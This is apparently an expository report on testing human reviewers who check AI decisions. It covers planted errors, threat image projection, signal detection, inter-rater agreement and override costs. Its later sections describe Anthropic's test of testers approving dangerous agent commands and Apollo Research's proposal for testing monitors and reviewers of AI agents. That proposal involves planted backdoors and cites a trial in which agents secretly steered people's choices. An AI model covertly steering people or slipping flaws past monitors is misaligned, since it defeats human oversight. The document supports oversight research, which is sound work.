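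Each wrong decision in the test needs a matching correct one. For the man whose payroll record counted one month's wages twice, the match might be a refusal with a similar file and confidence score, but with an income that is above the limit. Without such matches, a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check 19 restaurant recommendations, each in a correct version and a version that broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught more than 99% of the errors. But one model rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and this rose to 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully someone had checked them. People may behave differently, but a test with only wrong recommendations would miss this problem in both people and models.

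A planted file has to look like real work. It needs new names and reference numbers, recent dates that agree across the documents, and links that open. If a payslip is two years older than the claim, a caseworker may spot the test instead of the error. Software should choose at random when each file arrives and who gets it, since reviewers would soon notice a test that came every Monday morning.

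Each planted case should carry a label, hidden from the reviewer, that stops it from taking effect whatever she decides. The office must not send a letter or a payment for it, or count it in its figures on real claims. The office also has to plan for a caseworker who calls the employer named in the file, for instance by listing a phone number that reaches the test team.

The score counts how many wrong decisions and how many correct decisions the reviewer overrode. It should also show whether the reviewer found the actual fault, because someone who changes the refusal over a misspelt street name has caught the error by luck. In the restaurant experiment, reviewers named the requirement that the recommendation broke in 98% of their catches.

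Soon after a test, the office should tell the reviewer which files were planted and show her the evidence for the correct answer in each. She should be able to challenge that answer, and the office should correct her score if she is right. Reviewers discuss cases with each other, so a case is of little use as a secret test after a debriefing, and the office needs a steady supply of new ones.

### Threat images in airport baggage

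Airports have tested security officers this way for years. Officers rarely see a real bomb, so a system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. Many countries require the system. At many airports, European Union rules bar officers who score too low from screening until they retrain and pass a test.

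The scores seem to rank officers correctly but overstate how many real weapons they would find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that officers who do well on projected threats also do well on a separate certification test. But when 51 officers at a European airport rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no attacker would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Officers at this airport spotted 88% of the projected threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues expect them to spot fewer real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cited in the previous section, mentions real-world miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, though the threats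 and conditions may have been quite different.

Most of the unrealistic images came from projecting a weapon onto loose items in a tray. Officers found 65% of these images unrealistic, compared with 8% when the system projected the weapon into a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest combining weapon and baggage images in advance, so that someone can check the result. This works only where officers can't see the real bag, because otherwise they could notice that it doesn't match the screen. Caseworkers in a benefits office see only the file, so the office can prepare and check a whole case before using it.

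The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires officers who miss too many projected threats in a month to take more training. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the TSA replaces images that nearly everyone spots and reconsiders those that many officers miss. This keeps the test challenging, but the average score may then change because the images are different, even if officers have got no better or worse. An office could keep some cases of fixed difficulty so that it can compare scores from year to year. The GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results in the 2013 financial year, partly because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines.

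The TSA also runs covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. When an outside contractor repeated the local staff's tests at 40 airports, officers did worse than they had in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport had trouble finding testers whom its officers wouldn't recognise. An office can reduce this risk by having someone outside the reviewers' team prepare the cases. It can also check for leaks by occasionally showing reviewers a mixture of finished live and planted files and asking them to pick out the tests. If they do better than chance, the planted files are recognisable.

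It is less clear whether planted threats help people find real ones. The laboratory results of Becker and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that they can. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

### Telling poor detection from reluctance to override

A reviewer may approve a wrong decision without noticing anything odd, or may notice something odd and approve it anyway. The sensitivity and criterion of signal detection theory, introduced earlier, separate these two problems. In this theory, each file gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong the AI's decision looks, which you can picture as a point on a line. Wrong decisions mostly lie higher on the line than correct ones, but a messy file can make a correct decision look suspicious, and a tidy file can hide an error. In the simplest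 version, the correct and wrong decisions form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, and the reviewer overrides every decision above some threshold on the line.

Reviewer A overrides 2% of correct decisions, so A's threshold is 2.05 standard deviations above the centre of the correct ones. A also overrides 80% of wrong decisions, so the same threshold is 0.84 below the centre of the wrong ones. The sum of these distances, about 2.90, is the gap between the two centres and A's sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*).

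The criterion, *c* = −[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2, is the distance from the midpoint between the two centres to the threshold. Reviewer A has a *c* of 0.61. A reviewer with a higher *c* needs more doubt to override, and one with a negative *c* overrides even when the file looks more like a correct decision than a wrong one. Reviewer B has a *d′* of 1.36 and a *c* of 1.20, so B is worse than A at recognising errors and also needs more doubt before overriding.

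The table adds two invented reviewers, E and F, who are about as good as A at telling correct decisions from errors. As before, a missed error costs £500 and a wrong override costs £100. With no review, the 200 errors in 10,000 decisions would cost £100,000.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | Wrong-override rate | *d′* | *c* | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 | about £40,000 |
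| B | 30% | 3% | 1.36 | 1.20 | about £99,000 |
| E | 50% | 0.2% | 2.88 | 1.44 | about £52,000 |
| F | 95% | 11% | 2.87 | −0.21 | about £113,000 |

F catches more errors than any other reviewer but also overturns more than 1,000 correct decisions, so F does more harm than having no reviewer. E overrides too rarely. Both can recognise errors, so the office should look at why E is reluctant to override and F is eager to. Possible causes include the paperwork an override involves and a mistaken belief about how often the AI is wrong.

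B needs help recognising errors, such as clearer evidence, more time or training. Telling B to be more suspicious would make matters worse. If B adopted A's criterion but kept the same sensitivity, B would catch 53% of the errors but overturn 10% of the correct decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, B would catch 46 more errors and overturn about 680 more correct decisions.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. If the two curves have the same width, mistakes cost least when

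*c* = ln[(1 − *q*)*W* / (*qK*)] / *d′*

where *K* is again the cost of a missed error and *W* the cost of a wrong override. In the example, the fraction is 9.8 and its logarithm 2.28, so a reviewer with A's sensitivity should have a criterion of about 0.79. A is close to that already. B's best criterion would be about 1.68, which means overriding even less often than now, but B's mistakes would still cost about £93,000.

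The way software presents a case can change the criterion without changing sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than those without AI help, but their sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this effect. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. A review gate may not show the same shift, because these were word puzzles and saying that a theme is present isn't the same as overriding a machine.

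Both numbers are averages over different kinds of error. A reviewer may spot every duplicated wage but never notice when two people with the same name have been confused. The office should therefore also report the detection rate for each kind of planted error.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a much larger test with planted cases. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command, so each request is a small review gate. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

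Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

Testers also added little to the automated check. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

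With so many testers, the 95% confidence interval for the overall result is narrow, from about 12% to 16%. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity. If the testers also blocked 13.6% of harmless commands, their *d′* was zero, which is no better than blocking commands at random. If they blocked 3%, the share of requests that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work, their *d′* was about 0.8. Comparing the testers with the automated check also requires the check's rate of wrongly blocked commands in the same sessions, which Anthropic doesn't report either.

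The decline during a session is also hard to interpret without the rate at which testers blocked harmless commands. Suppose they blocked 3% of them early on. If that figure later fell to 0.5%, their *d′* stayed at 0.93 and they had only become more reluctant to block anything. If it stayed at 3%, their *d′* fell from 0.93 to 0.24 and they had become much worse at recognising danger. The decline may also reflect differences between people, because testers who got through more than 50 requests before the dangerous one may have been quicker to approve from the start.

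Anthropic published the result while announcing that the automated check would become the default for many users, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy their own work, so they may have been less careful than they would be at their jobs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment measures the group and can't identify good or bad reviewers within it.

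Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference is in the same direction as in the test environment. But users usually choose which mode to work in, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

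### How many cases are enough

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. For a reviewer who catches 6 of 20, the interval is 15% to 52%. Twenty planted errors are therefore often enough to tell these two reviewers apart, but not to reliably distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 70%. That would take about 290 planted errors for each reviewer. With 80 catches out of 100, the interval is still 71% to 87%.

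Measuring wrong overrides takes more cases because they are rarer. Given 20 planted cases in which the AI was right, A would approve them all about two times in three. When that happens, *d′* has no finite value, because *z* of zero is minus infinity. A common correction, which the restaurant experiment also used, adds half a case to the number of overrides and one to the number of cases. For a reviewer with 16 catches in 20 and no wrong overrides in 20, this gives a *d′* of 2.77 and a *c* of 0.59. Those are close to A's true values, but the 2.4% wrong-override rate used to calculate them comes entirely from the correction.

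Estimating the wrong-override rate from live work takes less effort. In 500 ordinary cases, A overrides about 18 decisions, including about 10 that were correct. A colleague needs to check only these 18 files to find the 10 wrong overrides among roughly 490 correct decisions. But ordinary files are probably easier than the planted ones, so combining a wrong-override rate from live work with a detection rate from planted errors may make *d′* look too high.

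Auditing approvals is a slower way to find missed errors. About 0.4% of A's approvals and 1.5% of B's contain an error. A colleague who rechecked 100 of B's approvals would have a 23% chance of finding no errors.

A clean audit still puts a limit on the error rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how much time AI saves, gives the rule. If *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the most one can claim with 95% confidence is that the error rate is no higher than

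1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Thirty clean audits are therefore consistent with an error rate of almost 10%, and 300 with a rate of about 1%. Lijo uses the rule to work out when someone can stop checking an AI's drafts. In one example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to sort out if it is missed. Checking is worth the time if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Showing that the error rate is below that takes 352 checked drafts without a mistake.

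Planted cases take reviewer time away from live files. In the invented benefits office example, six caseworkers could each review 60 files in a six-hour day. Giving each caseworker one planted error and one matching correct case a day would take 12 minutes of that time and provide 20 of each per person in four working weeks. The office would review 12 fewer live files a day. If those files were typical of the queue, about one extra error a day would get through.

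### How tests change the way reviewers work

People miss fewer errors when errors are more common, so planting errors can overstate how well reviewers do without a test. At the benefits office, one extra error per caseworker would raise the share of wrong decisions in the selected queue only from about 9% to 11%. In a queue where the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the same extra error would raise the share to about 3.5%. This is less of a problem for an office that tests all the time, because its reviewers are scored under their normal working conditions. But they might do worse if the tests stopped.

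Measuring reviewers' ordinary performance calls for a few planted cases that nobody notices, but keeping reviewers alert may call for frequent ones with immediate feedback. Airports use planted threat images for both purposes, so an officer's score partly reflects how the tests affect the officer's alertness.

Reviewers may also check less when they believe errors are rare. Lijo had an AI model check figures in briefs written by another model. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the reviewing model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, but it is a reason not to tell caseworkers that the AI rarely makes mistakes before testing whether they can find them.

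Reviewers may resent secret tests, especially if one failure can count against them. American airport officers who miss an item in a covert test must stop doing that task until they have retrained. This may make sense where one missed bomb could kill hundreds of people, but a single miss is weak evidence of someone's ability. Even A would miss at least one of five planted errors about two times in three. Besides telling reviewers in advance that some cases are tests, a benefits office could show each person their own score first, and wait for a reasonable number of test cases before judging anyone.

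Tests can also affect how people treat real cases. A caseworker who finds a strange discrepancy may decide that the file is a test and not ring the employer. If the claim is real, the testing has caused the kind of mistake it was meant to detect. The office should count a planted case as complete only when she has taken all the steps that a real one would need.

### A proposal for AI companies

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, propose similar tests for the companies that build the most advanced AI. They are concerned that these companies are giving AI agents more and more of the work of developing new AI, including checking other agents. People see very little of this work. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and staff review about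 50.

The paper proposes that a US standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, develop a reporting standard. Companies would give the results to the government, publish them in their safety reports, or both. One measure is the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for an attacker, that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. For major decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model, the company would also plant flawed proposals from AI agents and report how many the responsible staff overrode. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

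Pistillo and colleagues cite airport screening as a precedent for planting errors, along with American clinical laboratories, which face penalties if they fail to analyse samples whose true results are hidden from them. They acknowledge that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo has tested the automated monitors of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors. Anthropic's experiment wasn't such a test, since it used hired outsiders and not the staff who review the company's own agents.

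The share of planted flaws that get past everyone may be a poor measure of the reviewers' skill. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws and its monitors flag 900. If the reviewers see almost none of the other 100, the reported miss rate will be close to 10% however good they are. To test the reviewers, the company would have to send some planted flaws directly to them.

Neither measure includes sound work that reviewers wrongly reject, so an executive who rejected every proposal from an AI agent would get a perfect score on the flawed proposals. A company could detect this by also planting matching sound proposals and reporting how many of them its staff rejected.

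## Measuring whether reviewers agree with each other and with themselves

Planted cases measure accuracy, but someone must first establish the right answer to each one. An office can check whether its reviewers are consistent without knowing the right answers, by sending the same cases to several reviewers or sending old cases back to the reviewer who decided them. If one caseworker approves a refusal under the income limit and another overrides it on the same evidence, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody yet knows which. Collins notes in a blog post on such measurements that checking consistency also avoids many arguments about whether people's decisions are biased.

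### Blind double review and repeat review

In blind double review, two or more people decide the same case without seeing each other's decisions. The files should arrive in the ordinary queue so that reviewers don't take special care over them, and reviewers should not discuss a file until everyone has decided it. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that companies waste the chance to compare independent judgements in case conferences, where one person prepares the case and the others converge on that person's view. To avoid this, each participant would need to judge the case independently before the meeting.

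A random sample shows how often reviewers agree on ordinary work. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) used one to check whether distracting material added to AI agents' tasks had left the tasks intact. The researchers drew 30 items at random for each of six benchmarks and two kinds of distraction. Three of them independently judged each item, without seeing the verdicts of the AI models that had already accepted it. A benefits office might want to add extra difficult files to its sample, because reviewers rarely disagree about easy ones. It should then report the results for difficult files separately from the rest, or weight the results to match the real queue.

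The invented benefits office also has to choose how many people review each file. Its six caseworkers review 360 files a day. Second reviews of 18 files a day would take 5% of their time and produce 360 pairs of decisions in 20 working days. But six people form 15 pairs, so any two caseworkers would share only about 24 files. With the same 360 extra reviews, all six could review the same 72 files. Each pair would then share 72 files, but the smaller sample would cover fewer of the problems that occur in the queue.

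In repeat review, the office returns a finished case to the same reviewer without telling her that she has seen it before. The gap between reviews must be long enough for her to forget the case, and ordinary cases work better than memorable ones. If she remembers her first answer, she will probably repeat it and look more consistent than she is.

When a reviewer judges the same file twice, the evidence, the AI's output and the rules must be the same both times. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* describes a fingerprint analyst who calls a print a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. This is noise if the analyst saw only the print, but not if new ballistics evidence changed the analyst's mind. Repeat files, like planted ones, need a hidden label so that the office doesn't send a second letter. A changed answer may mean that the original decision was wrong, so someone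 should also recheck the real claim.

### When reviewers approve nearly everything

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers decide the same 100 invented cases. Both approve 95, both override the AI on 1, and each overrides 2 that the other approves, so they agree on 96%. But each approves 97 cases, so they would agree on most cases even if both had chosen their three overrides at random.

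Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In the example, chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 for approvals plus 0.03 × 0.03 for overrides, or 94.2%. Kappa is therefore

(0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.31

These reviewers agreed 1.8 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 5.8, which gives a kappa of about 0.31. Because that range is so small, a single case can change kappa greatly. If one reviewer had approved the file that both overrode, agreement would be 95% and kappa about −0.02.

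AC1, a measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. Kappa treats every decision as if it could be a random draw from the reviewer's usual mix of approvals and overrides. AC1 assumes that reviewers guess on only some cases, and that their guesses match half the time. If *p* is the share of all decisions that are approvals, AC1 estimates the share of guessed cases as 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when approvals and overrides are equally common. Here that is 11.6%, so chance agreement is 5.8%, and AC1 is

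(0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) ≈ 0.96

So the same 100 cases produce a kappa that looks poor and an AC1 that looks excellent. AC1 makes the agreement look better than it is, because two reviewers who each overrode a random 3% of files would be expected to score about 0.94. Kappa, however, depends heavily on how common errors are. Two reviewers with reviewer A's detection and wrong-override rates, whose mistakes are unrelated, would have a kappa of about 0.35 in a queue where 2% of decisions are wrong and 0.62 where 10% are, so an office can't apply the same kappa pass mark to both queues.

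Agreement on overrides needs its own figure. The two reviewers in the example made six overrides between them, and two of the six were on the same file. When one of them overrides a decision, the chance that the other does too is therefore about 33%, compared with 98% for approvals. The next table compares pairs of reviewers like A (who catches 80% of errors) and B (who catches 30%), again with unrelated mistakes and 2% of decisions wrong.

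| | Two like A | Two like B | Two who approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.35 | 0.04 | undefined |
| AC1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Chance that the other reviewer also overrides | 37% | 8% | no overrides |

Overall agreement and AC1 barely distinguish the first two pairs. Agreement on overrides does distinguish them, because reviewers who are good at finding errors often find the same ones. Overrides are rare, so measuring agreement on them takes many shared files.

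Kappa in this form works for two reviewers who have decided the same files. Fleiss' kappa extends it to several reviewers, but requires the same number of reviews for each file. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for gaps, such as when one caseworker was ill for a week. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between decisions on the same case, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between decisions drawn at random from all the cases. Files with only one review drop out, and every other file counts. Alpha can also take the size of a disagreement into account, which matters if two caseworkers both override a refusal but award different amounts. It doesn't solve the problem of rare overrides, though. In the example with 100 cases, alpha is 0.32.

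### Where the variation comes from

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in professional judgement. They separate three sources, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Level noise comes from differences in general severity, such as one judge giving longer sentences than another. Pattern noise comes from people reacting differently to particular cases, and occasion noise comes from one person's judgements varying over time. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of medical research, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise and calls the part that recurs stable pattern noise.

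Comparing override rates shows only whether one reviewer is stricter than another. Suppose caseworkers G and H each override 10 of the same 100 files, but G mostly overrides decisions about self-employed applicants and H mostly overrides decisions about families with lodgers. A self-employed applicant's result then depends on which of them reviews the file, even though their override rates are the same.

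Combining double and repeat review lets an office measure each source. Suppose, with invented figures, that caseworkers also set weekly hardship payments, and that all of them assess the same large set of files. For a typical file, the amounts they choose have a standard deviation of £50. The caseworkers' own averages across all the files have a standard deviation of £30, which is the level noise. The squares of these amounts add up, so pattern noise is

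√(50² − 30²) = £40

When the office gives caseworkers their old files again, the difference between a caseworker's two answers has a standard deviation of £34. Both answers contain occasion noise, so the office divides by √2 to get the occasion noise in one answer, £24. This leaves √(40² − 24²), or £32, for stable pattern noise. If a manager got every caseworker to the same average, total noise would fall only from £50 to £40. In a passage quoted by Econlib, the book argues that noise comes mostly from how different people react to particular cases.

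The best-known evidence on whether reviewers agree with each other is an audit of an insurance company. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman says the company wrote realistic, routine cases about insuring financial firms against fraud, and about 50 underwriters set a premium for each. The researchers then took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Premiums of $8,000 and $14,000, for example, differ by 55%.

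That was also the median difference between the underwriters, according to strategy+business. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. When asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, 828 senior executives in various industries gave a median answer of 10%. The underwriters and adjusters were choosing an amount from a wide range, without an AI's proposal in front of them. Caseworkers who apply an income limit have less room to differ, so an office can't assume that its own noise is as large.

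*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) measured agreement among people reviewing AI agents' data analyses, which addressed questions such as whether coffee affects health. Each of 40 analyses went to three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics, who judged whether it contained an error so serious that nobody should trust the result. The reviewers didn't know that an AI had produced the analyses. A majority passed 31 of the 40, but the average AC1 between pairs of reviewers was only 0.30.

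Miao and colleagues chose AC1 because most analyses passed, which can make kappa misleadingly low. However, the average pass rate was 69%, far below the 97% in the example above. If every reviewer passed about 69% of analyses, an AC1 of 0.30 means that two reviewers agreed on roughly 60% of them, compared with 57% by chance. The reviewers read summaries instead of the code and data, so some of their disagreement may be due to missing evidence.

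Experts agreed much more closely in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), where three of them scored AI-produced social science studies with an average kappa of 0.67. They used a rubric, fixed in advance, to judge whether the data could answer the question, whether the method supported a causal claim and whether the reported results matched the calculations. The rubric may have helped, but many of these studies also had obvious faults, such as invented references, which are easier to agree on. Zhu and colleagues did not measure disagreement among the reviewers at the gates in their experiment.

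### Agreement with the AI's answer shown and hidden

Disagreement between reviewers shows the minimum number of mistakes they made. If every case has one right answer, two reviewers who disagree on 4 of 100 cases have made at least four mistakes between them. They could also both be wrong on any of the cases where they agree. For example, reviewers who always follow the AI agree perfectly with each other and, on repeat review, with themselves, but they catch no errors.

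An office can test whether seeing the AI's output affects how often reviewers agree with each other by measuring their agreement with the output shown and again with it hidden. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a large test of this kind with 410 paid online workers. In the main part, groups of five labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, choosing from 20 themes. When the workers couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, all five workers in a group chose 8% of the labels it had suggested. When the software highlighted the suggestions in advance, all five chose 38%.

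The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the majority choices of people who had not seen them and 0.79 against those of people who had. A benefits office could likewise underestimate its AI's error rate if it measured the rate against the decisions of reviewers who saw the AI's answer first. Schroeder and colleagues caution that their task was subjective and that specialists might be harder to sway.

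In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among staff checking AI-generated video advertisements at their own company, Anoki. AI models flagged scenes in which the product looked wrong, such as a suitcase with wheels in the wrong place. Among reviewers who could see the flags, decisions about the product had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, while two reviewers who worked with the flags hidden had a Cohen's kappa of 0.17. The groups and the statistics differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

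One reviewer saw the same 60 advertisements with and without the flags, which removes the difference between people. The reviewer marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes with the flags and, about two weeks later, in 19% without them. The kappa between the two sets of decisions was 0.22. Because the screen had changed, this doesn't measure occasion noise alone. It may also reflect fatigue, because the reviewer marked fewer and fewer scenes and worked faster during the second review.

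Higher agreement might still mean better reviewing if the AI flags real defects that people overlook. On a separate set of scenes, labelled by people who had not seen the AI's verdicts, it flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes, but 30 of its 56 flags were wrong. In the main round, reviewers accepted 75% of its findings about the product. The advertisements in that round probably contained more defects, and nobody had labelled them independently, so Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how many of the accepted flags were right. An office can hide the AI's output to measure how much it influences reviewers, but it needs cases with known answers to tell whether that influence makes them more accurate.

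Showing reviewers the AI's labels doesn't always raise agreement much. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked an AI's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts and agreed on 70% to 80% of them. Hiding the labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. With two people and 40 texts, though, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

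### A vague rule or a careless reviewer

Reviewers may disagree because the rule is unclear or because one of them hasn't read the file properly. To start telling these causes apart, the office can sort the disagreements by reviewer and by type of case. If, for example, most of them concern applicants with lodgers and involve nearly every reviewer, the office should suspect that the rule on lodgers is unclear. If they involve one reviewer across many types of case, it should look at how that reviewer works.

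The office can then ask both reviewers for the fact and the rule that decided the case. If both cite the same bank statement but only one counts a lodger's rent as income, they have read the file but understood the rule differently, and rewriting it could help. Rewriting won't help if one of them never opened the payslip that contradicts the AI. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that people's labels for the attitudes expressed in texts were hard to judge without knowing which words each person had focused on. The labelling guidelines also needed to say whether implied attitudes counted or only explicit ones.

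Having reviewers decide the same cases again can also help explain why they disagree. Two caseworkers with firm but different readings of a rule will usually each repeat their earlier answers, while one who skims may change hers. Repeat review doesn't identify a reviewer who approves everything, because her answers are consistent too.

Reviewers given the same instructions may still disagree if those instructions are too vague. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), two people used the same wording to judge whether an AI companion's new remark about itself added anything to its earlier ones, and could not agree. The researchers concluded that the question had no stable yes-or-no answer under that instruction, but did not test whether a different instruction would have worked better. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight people labelled pairs of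 items without seeing an AI judge's verdicts. Agreement was low on the 30 pairs that at least two people had labelled (Fleiss' kappa 0.135, alpha 0.144). The people had only brief instructions, while the AI judge had defined scoring levels and examples, so a difference between their labels and the judge's was not necessarily a mistake by either.

A benefits office could test its suspicion by adding examples to the lodger rule and sending the same caseworkers a new set of files. If they now agree about lodgers, the old wording probably caused the disagreement. They may still disagree about questions such as what counts as "exceptional hardship", and the office then has to decide how much variation it will accept.

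A reviewer who often disagrees with colleagues may be catching errors that they miss. If A worked in a team of people like B, A would override many wrong decisions that the others approved, and would disagree about them more often than anyone else. Before the office treats an outlier as a poor reviewer, someone should work out the right answers to the disputed files.

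## Checking whether overrides make decisions better

Reviewers change an outcome only when they override the AI. To learn whether a gate improves decisions, an organisation therefore has to find out how many overrides corrected an error, how many replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Weighing corrections against new mistakes

In the invented example of 10,000 decisions, the gate produces more wrong outcomes with either reviewer than the AI does alone.

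| | AI alone | With reviewer A | With reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 200 | 40 | 140 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 196 | 294 |
| Wrong outcomes | 200 | 236 | 434 |
| Share of overrides that were right | – | 45% | 17% |

Whether the office should keep either reviewer depends on the cost of a missed error, *K*, and the cost of a wrong override, *W*. A's overrides save 160*K* and cost 196*W*. Before counting reviewer time, they are worth having when

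160*K* > 196*W*, or *K* / *W* > 1.225

A missed error therefore has to be only about 23% worse than a wrong override. For B, the condition is 60*K* > 294*W*, so a missed error has to be more than 4.9 times as bad.

At the invented costs used earlier (£500 for a missed error and £100 for a wrong override), A's overrides gain the office £60,400 and B's gain £600. Reviewing all 10,000 cases at £5 each costs £50,000, so the net result is a gain of about £10,000 from A and a loss of about £49,000 from B. This is consistent with the break-even rule for sending cases to a reviewer.

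An office can check whether overrides help without finding the errors that reviewers missed. A colleague works out the right answer for a random sample of overridden cases, without knowing which answer came from the AI. An override counts as right only if the reviewer's replacement was correct, since someone can reject a wrong payment and put another wrong one in its place. Overrides do more good than harm if the share that were right is above *W* / (*K* + *W*), which is 50% when both mistakes are equally bad and about 17% at the costs above. If 45 of 100 sampled overrides by A were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to 55%. The whole interval is above 17%, which would show that A's overrides are useful at those costs. But it includes 50%, so the sample wouldn't show whether they would be useful if both mistakes were equally bad.

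### The AI, the person and the two together

The office should also compare the gate with what its caseworkers would do without the AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that A working alone would get 500 of the 10,000 decisions wrong. If the office replaced A's unaided work with a gate, it could truthfully report cutting mistakes by more than half, from 500 to 236, without noticing that the AI alone would have made only 200.

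All three results should come from the same kinds of case. The office can run the software on any file, including those that caseworkers decided without it. But a caseworker who has already judged a file can't judge it afresh with the AI's answer on the screen, so the office can instead choose at random which files caseworkers decide with the AI and which without.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, shows why the third comparison matters. A clinician and an AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 75% with their usual resources, 82% with the AI when they gave their opinion first, and 85% when the AI gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group. Clinicians therefore did better with the AI than without it, but the trial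 gives no evidence that their input improved on the AI's own assessments.

Whether adding a person helps seems to depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 human–AI experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), drawing on an essay in the medical journal JAMA, reports that working together improved on people alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the AI's results worse when the AI was better. In a medical example from the same essay, summarised by epocrates, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians using it.

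The essay predicts that AI working alone could be ready for some medical work by 2030. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in that outcome, because one runs an AI health company and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases rather than real patients.

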